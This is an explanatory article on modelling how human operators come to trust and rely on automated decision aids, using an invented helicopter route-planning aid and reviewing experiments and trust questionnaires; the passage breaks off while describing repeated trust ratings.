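# Modelling how operators come to trust automated decision aids

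## What operator trust in a decision aid is, and why it is modelled

An automated decision aid recommends a judgement or an action to a person, called the operator, who makes the final decision. Examples include a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a planner that proposes a flight route. An autopilot is not a decision aid in this strict sense because it acts by itself, but much of the research on trust comes from autopilots and automatic plant controllers and can be applied to decision aids with some care. Operators seldom understand an aid well enough to check each recommendation from first principles, and they often have no time to try, so whether they follow its recommendations depends a good deal on how far they trust it.

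Research on operator trust in machines began in earnest in the 1980s. From 1987, Bonnie Muir applied theories of trust between people to machines, and in the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray tested some of her ideas on people running a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant. Meanwhile, the American armed forces paid for "pilot's associates", suites of cockpit aids meant to behave like a capable crew member. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) reports that the Army's helicopter version was developed under a five-year, $80 million contract.

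### A route aid for a helicopter crew

Suppose a helicopter crew flies with an aid that recommends routes. The crew, the aid and all its figures are invented, but the task is realistic. The Army's associate included a route planner, and Pearson and colleagues (2016) had 126 people choose routes for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool gave them conflicting advice.

The invented aid recommends routes using stored map data on terrain, masts, wires and hostile positions. A recommendation is right if the route actually avoids these hazards and wrong otherwise. The map data are current for 80% of recommendations and outdated for the other 20%. The aid is right 95% of the time when the data are current, but only 60% of the time when they are outdated.

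| Map data (invented figures) | Share of recommendations | Right under this condition | Right, per 100 in all | Wrong, per 100 in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 95% | 76 | 4 |
| Outdated | 20% | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Overall | 100% | 88% | 88 | 12 |

Reliability is the share of an aid's recommendations that are correct, overall or under stated conditions. The overall figure here is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. This is slightly misleading, because the aid's reliability is not 88% under either condition.

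### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. A crew that could confirm every route by looking out of the window would face no uncertainty and have little need for trust. A crew comparing routes in a classroom is not vulnerable, because it has nothing to lose. It may have opinions about the aid but does not yet depend on it. Trust also depends on the goal, since the same crew might trust the aid to find a short route but not a concealed one.

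In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, tries to connect these two much-cited definitions by treating the attitude as an input to the intention. A person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, then is either willing to rely or refuses. The helicopter crew may think equally well of its aid over a training area and over hostile ground, but be willing to follow it only over the training area. Lee and See reach a similar arrangement using an older theory from social psychology by Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

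Trust can also be modelled as a probability instead of an attitude. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a model by Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman in which trust is the reliability that the operator perceives the system to have in given situations. This is convenient for calculation, but the estimate should have its own name, expectation, because the same estimate can support different attitudes. Two crews may both expect the route aid to be right 60% of the time on old maps, but the crew that reads terrain badly may find this good enough while the other does not. Dzindolet and colleagues make much the same objection when they argue that predicted reliability means little until the operator has a standard to compare it with.

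Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or rejects a recommendation. Operators may rely on an aid they distrust, or not rely on one they trust. For example, a crew might distrust an aid after catching it using an outdated map twice in a week. If a valley forks ten seconds ahead and nobody has studied the chart, the crew might still follow the aid's recommendation to go left. An observer would be wrong to treat this full reliance as evidence of trust.

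A second crew might have flown forty good routes with the aid and be glad to take the next one. If its squadron had forbidden use of the software until a map update arrived, the crew would plan on paper. It would still have high trust in the aid, but the ban would prevent it from relying on the aid.

Time pressure can also prevent reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but run out of time to engage it. Whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance presumably depends on whether following the machine takes less effort than doing without it. Lee and See list several other influences that combine with trust to affect whether operators rely on the automation, including workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

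This makes it risky to infer trust from use. In simulator trials of the Army's associate, eight pilots could switch off any of the functions that rearranged their displays. All eight left every function on, although they reported occasionally having to correct or override some of them, and Miller takes their choice as a sign of trust. It may well be, since the pilots also rated the system as useful and highly predictable. Still, they had come to try out this equipment, and leaving a function on takes no effort. Similarly, participants in an earlier experiment by Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes relied on automation more heavily when the risk was higher. But as Pearson and colleagues point out, the experiment did not measure trust, so the result cannot show whether trust rose or something else led to the choice.

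### Calibration

Calibration is the match between trust and the aid's actual reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is high, a large change in capability produces a comparably large change in trust. Specificity, their other property, is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to a particular moment and situation (temporal specificity).

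The route aid shows why overall calibration is not enough. As a simplification, we can treat the crew's trust as how often it expects the aid to be right. If the crew expects 88% on every flight, its expectation matches the aid's overall reliability. But the aid is right 95% of the time with current maps and 60% with outdated ones, so the crew's expectation is 7 percentage points too low in the first case and 28 points too high in the second. A questionnaire that asked only for a general impression of the aid would not detect these errors.

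For the same reason, Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Reliance is appropriate when it matches the aid's capability in the situation at hand. With more trust, the hypothetical crew would make better decisions when the maps are current but worse decisions when they are old.

### Two kinds of error and what they cost

Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct ones. Older papers, following Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse.

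The more famous accidents come from over-reliance. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the computer listed the matching beacons and the crew selected the first, which was at Bogotá, well behind them. The computer turned the aircraft towards Bogotá, and shortly afterwards it hit a mountain. Cali is a slightly awkward example of misplaced trust, because the computer recommended nothing outright and the crew picked the top entry from what Dzindolet and colleagues themselves call an overlearned behaviour. Habit can produce over-reliance even when little trust is involved.

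Under-reliance usually does less harm per occasion than over-reliance and leaves less damage to investigate. When operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, the mills lost part of the benefit. Warnings are an exception, because ignoring even one can be disastrous.

The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. If the invented crew accepts every recommendation, it flies 12 wrong routes in 100 and discards no good ones. If it accepts only the recommendations made from current maps, it flies 4 wrong routes and discards 12 good ones. The second policy makes 16 errors instead of 12, but it avoids 8 wrong routes, so it is better if flying a wrong route does more than one and a half times as much harm as discarding a good one. This is surely true for a helicopter near masts and hostile positions. The calculation assumes that the crew can tell which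 maps are outdated, and that rejecting a wrong route does no harm because the crew finds a safe one by itself.

An operator can therefore over-rely on an aid in a particular case without having judged badly. If 5% of the routes made from current data are wrong, a crew that accepts one of them has still made a sensible decision. Dzindolet and colleagues use "misuse" more narrowly, to mean relying on an aid when ignoring it would have served the operator better. They apply the term to the operator's policy of relying on the aid, rather than to a single outcome.

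Their experiments found both errors. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was there. In one experiment, an aid gave its answer first. It was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the participants knew the figure. They erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, and this tilt towards over-reliance appeared at every level of reliability. The comparison is fair only if the photographs the aid got wrong were no harder to judge unaided than those it got right.

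In the companion studies, participants gave their own answers before they saw the aid's opinion. Afterwards they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. When the researchers analysed the written justifications from one of these experiments, 23% of the participants said that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Low trust was therefore one of several stated reasons, and most participants did not give it. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal from over-reliance to under-reliance to the order in which people saw the aid's opinion. That is plausible, but the over-reliance finding also came from many small judgements, and the under-reliance finding from a single choice about money.

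### The loop, and the uses of a model

Trust, treated as fixed so far, changes as operators use the aid. They start with attitudes and expectations drawn from training, the aid's reputation and earlier use, and these shape how much they rely on it. They then see some part of the outcome and revise their expectations, which influence the next decision. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop that can reinforce itself in two ways. An operator who distrusts an aid leaves it unused, learns little about it, and so has no reason to trust it more. An operator who trusts it highly may watch it less, miss its occasional faults, and trust it even more. As a result, two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can end up with one always using the aid and the other never using it.

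How much operators can learn about an automated system without relying on it depends on the kind of automation. According to Lee and See, people can compare the output of a system that cues possible targets with the raw scene even if they don't act on it, but they can't see how well an automatic pump controller performs until they let it run the pump. The route aid falls somewhere between, because the crew sees every recommendation, including those it rejects, but never finds out how a rejected route would have turned out.

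Accepted routes can also mislead the crew. Suppose the aid uses an old map and wrongly recommends a route past a hostile position that the map does not show, but nobody there happens to see the aircraft. The crew lands, counts the recommendation as a success, and expects slightly more of the aid next time. Operators revise their expectations based on the outcome they perceive, so a model has to keep the perceived outcome separate from the actual one.

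One use for such a model is to predict reliance, meaning which recommendations the crew will accept, check or reject, and under what conditions. This prediction is needed even if the aid improves. Dzindolet and colleagues cite Robert Sorkin and David Woods's analysis of a monitoring task, in which the alarm setting that gave the best performance for the machine alone was not the best for the machine and its operator together. The prediction will be rough, because trust is only one cause of reliance, and Lee and See think it matters less in stable work governed by procedure than in situations too complex for anyone to evaluate fully. Military helicopter flying involves both. Miller describes crews with extensive training in set procedures who must also respond within moments to threats that their plans did not cover.

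A model also helps in choosing training. The invented aid relies on outdated maps for a fifth of its recommendations, and these include two-thirds of its wrong ones (8 out of 12). A crew that trained on ten ordinary flights, with one recommendation each, would see an average of 0.8 wrong recommendations based on outdated maps. If the flights are independent, the chance of seeing none is 43% (0.92 to the tenth power). Such a crew could finish training with a high opinion of the aid that fits what it saw, but no experience of the aid's errors with outdated maps, where that opinion is most mistaken.

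The remaining use is to find where errors will go unnoticed. At these points the crew accepts a wrong recommendation and nothing in the flight reveals it, so neither the crew nor an instructor reading the mission report has reason to correct the crew's expectation of the aid. Counting accidents will not locate these points, since by definition they have not yet caused one. To find them, an analyst has to ask at each step what the aid did, how the crew responded, and what the crew could see.

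## Identifying what the operator's trust rests on

An analyst needs to list what influences the crew's trust in the aid before asking what the crew can see at each step. Some influences act before the crew first uses the aid, some while the crew is deciding about a particular route, and some only after the flight. The order matters because early influences affect how much evidence the crew collects later.

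Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang et al., who apply the model to autonomous vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the influences on it. Situational trust varies with the circumstances of use, such as task difficulty and workload. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the system, through reputation or use. Because learned trust can form before an operator first uses a system, the layers are not quite stages in time. If a crew has heard in the mess that route aids are useless, that opinion belongs to the learned layer even though the crew has never flown with one.

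### What there is to know about an aid

Lee and See divide the information that learned trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably it does it. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. In the example of the invented route aid, the crew's record of good and bad routes is information about performance. Knowing that the aid plans from stored maps is information about process, and knowing that its designers meant it to avoid hazards rather than save fuel is information about purpose.

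People seem to distinguish to some extent between an aid's performance and its process when judging how much to trust it. In Lee and Moray's simulated juice plant, participants rated their trust on separate scales. Changes in how well the plant ran showed up mainly in the ratings of performance, while a fault affected the ratings of process most.

Knowing the aid's process is especially valuable to the route-aid crew because it can correct their expectations before anything goes wrong. If they know the aid cannot detect anything newer than its map, they can expect less of it on old maps from the first flight. If they had only the aid's record, they would have to work out from scattered errors that old maps were the main problem.

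Operators can tolerate an aid's faults better if they know when it fails. Lee and See cite a 1994 finding by Victor Riley that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. They also cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. This makes sense, since an operator can allow for a constant error. A model therefore needs inputs for both how often the aid fails and whether the operator knows the conditions under which it fails.

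### Before first use

Operators bring a general disposition to trust machines. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured this disposition with a questionnaire, then had 75 adults complete 40 trials of a memory task with a fallible aid. For aids of equal reliability, participants who scored ten points higher on the questionnaire ended with about 4.5 points more trust on a 100-point scale. A ten-point difference in the aid's reliability went with a difference of about 13 points in final trust. Disposition had no detectable effect on how much trust changed after each trial, so a modeller could reasonably use it to set the starting level of trust and omit it when modelling later changes.

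A trusting operator is not necessarily gullible, so an analyst should not assume that the most trusting crew will over-rely on automation the most. Lee and See describe an experiment by Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure "complacency", a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say that this needs further study.

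Before first use, operators have no record of an aid's performance, so their trust has to rest on something else. Muir predicted that operators would first judge a machine's predictability, then its dependability, and only later develop faith in it. Her experiments with Moray found the reverse, with faith developing early, when participants had read a description of what the automation was for. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available rather than developing in a fixed series of stages. Operators of a new route aid may have a confidently written manual but no record of the aid's performance, which would favour early faith.

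Reputation can also compete with direct experience. People normally respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in an experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. A model based only on the crew's own flights would miss such an influence, but interviews about what the crew has heard would probably reveal it.

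Many people also expect machines to be nearly perfect, which makes an error more surprising. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task. Lee and See cite these experiments as evidence that such expectations can lead people to reject an aid once they find it imperfect. The students were also more willing to reject an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid. Later experiments by the same group tried explaining to people why an aid might err. A model should therefore include two opposing effects of expecting perfection, since it raises initial trust but may increase the loss of trust after a visible error.

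### Experience with automation and AI

Riley found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, argue that the relationship between familiarity and trust is curved: people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate their understanding and rely on it too readily, and people who know a lot are more discriminating.

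They tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

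The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. The background score combined factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

This supports a rather shallow curve, and its upper end is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale where the highest score was near 0.9, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the advice may have been right, so the experiment shows who was influenced most by AI advice more clearly than who was misled most.

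The sample was the general public, not military operators. Horowitz and Kahn defended this choice by saying there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. A later study gives some reason to expect a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

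The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates were 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the summary tables, and 6.5% and 11.6% in the text, but in both cases the cadets' rate was a little over half the public's. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the source was. By the text's figures, they changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public, whose rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the source was a human or an AI mattered little to either group.

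Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that cadets have better calibrated trust, perhaps because of their military education and training with AI. The two groups scored almost the same on a general measure of trust in AI, with 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public. So if training explains the difference in behaviour, it presumably makes people more selective rather than less trusting.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the result may be that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, when guessing between friend and enemy would give 50%. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice from any source. The cadets' lower rate of changing answers may therefore reflect their skill as much as any understanding of AI. The two groups were also surveyed three years apart. A modeller should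 record how well operators perform the task unaided before attributing differences in trust to their background.

### At the moment of use: the aid against the alternative

The operator's own ability is central to the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues, in which the operator estimates how reliable the aid is and how reliable their own judgement would be without it. The difference is the aid's perceived utility, which influences trust. It also affects motivation, since an operator who sees little advantage in working alone has little reason to make the effort.

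Suppose, as another invented figure, that the helicopter crew finds a safe route 75% of the time when planning by itself, whatever the age of the aid's map. (The earlier comparison of errors assumed that the crew always found one.) The crew should then accept the aid's routes when the map is current, because 95% is better than 75%, and plan for itself when the map is outdated, because 75% is better than 60%.

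| Crew's policy (invented figures) | Safe routes per 100 |
|---|---|
| Always plan unaided | 75 |
| Always accept the aid's route | 88 |
| Accept on current maps, plan unaided on old ones | 91 |

Now suppose that the crew correctly estimates the aid's overall reliability at 88%, but believes it can find a safe route 90% of the time without the aid. It will plan every route unaided and get 75 safe routes instead of 91. A questionnaire about the aid alone would not explain this behaviour, because the crew's mistake is in its estimate of its own reliability.

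Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own performance than in an automated system's, even though the system was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. Riley compared students with pilots and found that the students had greater self-confidence and gave the automation fewer tasks. Lee and Moray likewise found that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control when the reverse was true.

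Operators' self-confidence can also depend on how well they know the area. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. A helicopter crew might similarly abandon its aid quickly after errors over its home training area but keep using it abroad, where the crew has less local knowledge to rely on.

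The size of the effect varies widely, however. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, each additional correct answer in practice lowered the chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice by only about one percentage point. Practice scores are a rough measure of confidence, and people may not learn how good they are from five rounds.

### Workload and danger

An operator may have to choose between trusting an aid and trusting another person, rather than between the aid and their own judgement. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, begins with a mid-air collision in 2002 between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems on board had directed one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but the second ignored the system because an air traffic controller had told him to descend.

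In the convoy experiment, 126 undergraduates each made a single decision about the safest route through a hostile city. A map of bomb explosions and insurgent activity implicitly favoured one of three routes, while an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended a different one. After choosing, the participants rated their trust in each source, the workload and the danger.

Participants who reported a higher workload trusted the map modestly less, by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of workload. Those who perceived more danger trusted the officer more, by a similar amount, but perceived danger had no detectable effect on trust in the map. Disposition was a stronger predictor than workload or perceived danger, and it predicted trust in both the map and the officer, even though the scale included general statements about people such as "I believe in human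 goodness".

Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people have less capacity left to work out whether an automated tool deserves trust. It is also possible that distrusting the map made the choice harder, since the researchers did not vary the workload or the danger, and participants rated everything after they had decided. The workload questionnaire also had low internal consistency (0.49, compared with at least 0.87 for the multi-item trust scales).

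Other research links higher workload to greater reliance, or at least to less checking. According to Lee and See, people who monitored highly reliable automation alongside several other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do detected almost all of them. Repeat studies with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults found the same pattern. Operators who check less are not necessarily careless, because watching a reliable system takes time from their other work.

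These findings are compatible, because a crew short of time may follow an aid it distrusts. A model should therefore let workload affect reliance directly, in addition to any effect it has through trust.

Lyons and Stokes found that their 40 participants relied more on automation when risk was higher. This does not directly contradict Pearson's result, because Lyons and Stokes measured reliance under imposed risk, whereas Pearson and colleagues measured trust alongside self-rated risk. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human adviser in the earlier study gave consistent recommendations. It would therefore be unwise to give danger a fixed positive or negative effect on a crew's trust in its aid. The analyst should ask what the crew would use instead of the aid, and how dangerous the crew thinks that alternative would be.

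### After an outcome

Yang and colleagues designed a task to see how single outcomes change trust, recording the person's unaided answer, the aid's recommendation and the final answer separately. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then saw 40 pairs of pictures and tried to pick the one in each pair that they had seen before. After each first choice, the aid recommended left or right and the participant made a final choice. Participants then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

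| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose after correct recommendations and fell after wrong ones, and the falls were larger. For participants who were right both before and after the advice, one wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as three correct ones raised it. The aid was wrong in up to 30% of trials, so the effect was not confined to rare, startling failures. The aid's reliability did not significantly change the size of individual adjustments, but participants with less reliable aids experienced more failures. Average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability.

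Trust also depended on how the recommendation affected the participant's final answer. When the participant's first answer was right and the aid's recommendation was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the wrong answer but by only 3.7 if they kept the right one. When the recommendation was correct, trust rose by 1.9 points if it led the participant to correct a wrong answer and by 1.2 if it confirmed a right one.

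Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016) had already reported both effects in *How users adjust trust in automation*. People penalised a wrong recommendation less when it did not harm the final result, and gave less credit for a right one when they were better able to do the task alone. The 2021 study also tested for the counterparts of these effects. A good final result did not significantly increase the credit for a correct recommendation, and the extra penalty for a wrong recommendation when the participant's first answer had been right was only marginal (4.2 against 5.0 points). A modeller therefore has good grounds for including the two effects found in both studies, but much weaker grounds for including the other two.

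Yang and colleagues describe these influences as irrational biases. That seems too harsh for the extra credit operators give an aid when it corrects their mistakes, since it has helped them more than an aid that repeats what they already knew. The smaller loss of trust after harmless errors is harder to defend, but other differences between the participants might partly explain it. Those whose trust fell by 5.0 points had followed the aid's wrong advice, while those whose trust fell by 3.7 had rejected it. They may also have differed in how sure they were of their first answer, or in how much they trusted the aid beforehand.

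A newer experiment with an AI aid shows how much the consequences of an error can matter. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 35 students 60 puzzles in which they had to find a rotated copy of a three-dimensional object. The aid then tried to identify the object the student had chosen. When a student had chosen wrongly, the aid sometimes misidentified the choice as the correct object, which gave false reassurance, and sometimes as another incorrect object.

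The aid was wrong in both cases, but in the latter the mismatch correctly warned the student that there was a problem. Average trust fell by 0.8 points after these mismatches and by 7.0 after false reassurance. (The text reports a gap of nearly 9 points, but these averages imply 6.2.) Students ended with the right decision 63% of the time after these mismatches and 24% of the time after false reassurance, when they also decided more quickly. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in trust to the worse outcome. The students may also have resented being told they were right when they were wrong, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Jessie Yang co-wrote all three studies, so replication by another group would be valuable.

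### Why operators learn from outcomes

The memory task had only two pictures, so feedback on the final choice always let participants work out whether the aid had been right. They lowered their trust after wrong recommendations even when their own final answers were right. The accuracy of their final answers affected how much they adjusted their trust but did not reverse the direction of the adjustment.

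A helicopter crew seldom has this information, and may count a wrong route as a success if the aircraft passes a hostile position unseen. Laboratory participants who were right despite bad advice lost an average of 3.7 points of trust, but a crew that succeeds despite bad advice may well gain trust. Because the crew has little besides outcomes to judge the aid by, the laboratory results probably understate how strongly outcomes influence trust in the field.

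Suppose, as another invented figure, that the danger becomes apparent on one wrong route in four. A crew that accepts all 100 recommendations flies 12 wrong routes but notices only 3 of them. If it counts its 97 safe arrivals as correct recommendations, it could reasonably expect the aid to be right 97% of the time, when the aid's actual reliability is 88%. Even an attentive, unbiased crew could make this error.

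A crew might also make the opposite mistake and blame the aid for a good route because they ran into a storm that no map could have shown. The memory task cannot show how people react to such bad luck, because anyone who followed a correct recommendation always got the right answer. For a real aid, the model should therefore also record how far the crew holds the aid responsible for the outcome.

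### Inputs in the order in which they act

| Input | Evidence | Direction of effect | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | Yang and colleagues (2021); Pearson and colleagues | Raises trust; no detected effect on single adjustments | 75 adults; 126 undergraduates |
| Stated purpose and reputation | Muir and Moray, and Bliss and colleagues, both cited by Lee and See | Can create early faith; favourable gossip can offset false alarms | Participants in a simulated plant and in a warning task |
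| Expectation of near-perfection | Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, cited by Lee and See | Raises initial trust; can lead to rejection after errors | Nearly 275 students |
| Background in AI | Horowitz and Kahn | AI advice has most influence at middling levels | 9,000 members of the public in nine countries |
| Military education, mixed with task skill | Kahn and colleagues | Fewer changed answers; more attention to how well tested the source is | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public |
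| Self-confidence | Lee and Moray, and Riley, both cited by Lee and See | Lowers reliance, especially when trust is low | Simulated-plant operators; pilots and students |
| Workload | Pearson and colleagues; monitoring studies cited by Lee and See | Lower reported trust, but also less checking | 126 undergraduates; participants including experienced pilots |
| Danger | Pearson and colleagues; Lyons and Stokes | More trust in a human source; more reliance on automation in the other study | 126 undergraduates; 40 participants |
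| Correctness of the recommendation, where the operator can tell | Yang and colleagues (2021) | Right: up 1.2 to 1.9 points; wrong: down 3.7 to 5.0 | 75 adults |
| Final result | Yang and colleagues (2016); Yang and colleagues (2021); Kim and colleagues | A wrong recommendation costs less trust if the result is good | Users of a decision aid; 75 adults; 35 students |
| Operator's ability to manage alone | Yang and colleagues (2016); Yang and colleagues (2021) | Reduces the credit for a right recommendation | Users of a decision aid; 75 adults |

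## Measuring trust and reliance

To use these inputs in a model, an analyst needs numbers for the crew's trust and reliance. The right measure depends on how the model will use the number. The trust that a crew brings to its first flight changes slowly, so the analyst can measure it once, with a long questionnaire. To find how much one wrong route lowers trust, the analyst needs measurements before and after that route, using a form short enough to fill in twice in a cockpit. To predict which routes the crew will accept, the analyst also needs a record of what it did with earlier ones.

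*Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) addresses how to measure trust that changes during a task. A follow-up paper, *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, describes how the group compared common measures on eight criteria. The choice of measure depended on how much the researchers expected trust to change and how often the teammates interacted.

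| Measure | What it captures | How often | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire | General beliefs and feelings about the aid | Before and after a session | Misses changes within the session |
| Single repeated rating | Level of trust at that moment | After each use, or every half-minute or so | Operators ignore the prompt; the number gives no reasons |
| Accepting, checking, rejecting | Reliance | At every recommendation | Much besides trust affects it |
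| Gaze and heart rate | Attention and arousal | Continuously | Hard to interpret; sensors lose data |

### Long questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) presents the most widely used trust questionnaire, a 12-item checklist developed for the US Air Force. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by "trust", rather than take items from theories of trust as earlier questionnaires had.

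Jian and colleagues first asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics to describe trust and distrust in writing, and to judge which words on a long list were related to trust. This gave them 96 words. Next, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust in general, some for trust between people, and some for trust in automated systems. The ratings for trust and distrust had strong negative correlations, of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one scale.

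The researchers kept 30 words and had another 30 people rate the similarity of all 435 pairs. They then used cluster analysis to group the words rated as similar, and wrote a statement for each group. "Beware" became "I am wary of the system", and "sneaky" and "steal" together became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". Some groups were odder, such as the one behind "The system is reliable", which contained love and friendship as well as reliability and honesty. Operators rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

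None of these participants was rating a machine they had used, so the checklist rests on what English speakers at one university associated with the word "trust". Reviewers for George Mason University's database of rating scales also object that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and said it still needed a test of whether operators use a system less and rate it lower as it gets worse.

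Researchers still adopted the checklist widely. *Positive Bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (2019) counts at least 100 reports that used it unaltered, and warns that its scores are biased towards favourable ratings. Other researchers reword items to suit their own systems, often without checking that the new version still measures the same thing. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undermine its validity.

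An analyst studying the route aid might drop the two items that ask whether it is deceptive or underhanded, because they seem strange questions to ask about a map program. Suppose the crew would have marked 1 on both. Each 1 becomes a 7 when the analyst reverses the negative items so that high scores always mean trust. If the crew scores 4 on each of the other ten items, its average is 4.5 on the full checklist and 4.0 on the shortened one. The crew's attitude is the same in both cases, but comparing the shortened checklist's average with published averages would make the crew seem less trusting than it is.

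The Human-Computer Trust scale, published by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor in 2000, started from factors that experienced computer users associated with trusting a computer. Its 25 items cover perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. According to Aalto University's summary, *Human Computer trust*, the emotional components are the strongest indicators of trust, but nobody has yet reported a full validation of the scale.

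This scale is worth considering if a crew seems to like or dislike an aid for reasons that the aid's record does not explain. The items on understandability would also help show whether a crew knows how the route aid plans. However, a crew could be attached to a familiar aid without thinking it will help, and a single total would combine attachment with belief in the aid's usefulness.

McGrath et al. (2025) cite a review that found 30 scales for aspects of trust. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, present a nine-item scale that the Institute for Defense Analyses developed for military systems, with items on understanding and performance. A shorter form takes less time, but the crew still has to stop work to complete it. If they wait until after landing, they report how much they trust the aid then, which may differ from how much they trusted it when they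 accepted the route.

### A single rating, repeated

A single rating of trust is quick enough to repeat. Lee and Moray used a ten-point scale in their simulated plant, and Yang and colleagues could calculate how much one wrong recommendation reduced trust only because their participants rated it after every trial. However, one number can't show whether trust fell because the aid performed badly or because its method seemed unsuitable. It also relies on operators understanding the question in the same way, and some controllers speak of a tool's reliability rather than their trust in it.

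In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) collected trust ratings during the task. Their Continuous Online Numerical Score runs from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust). The operator presses one key to raise it, another to lower it and a third to leave it unchanged, and a reminder flashes 30 seconds after the last report.

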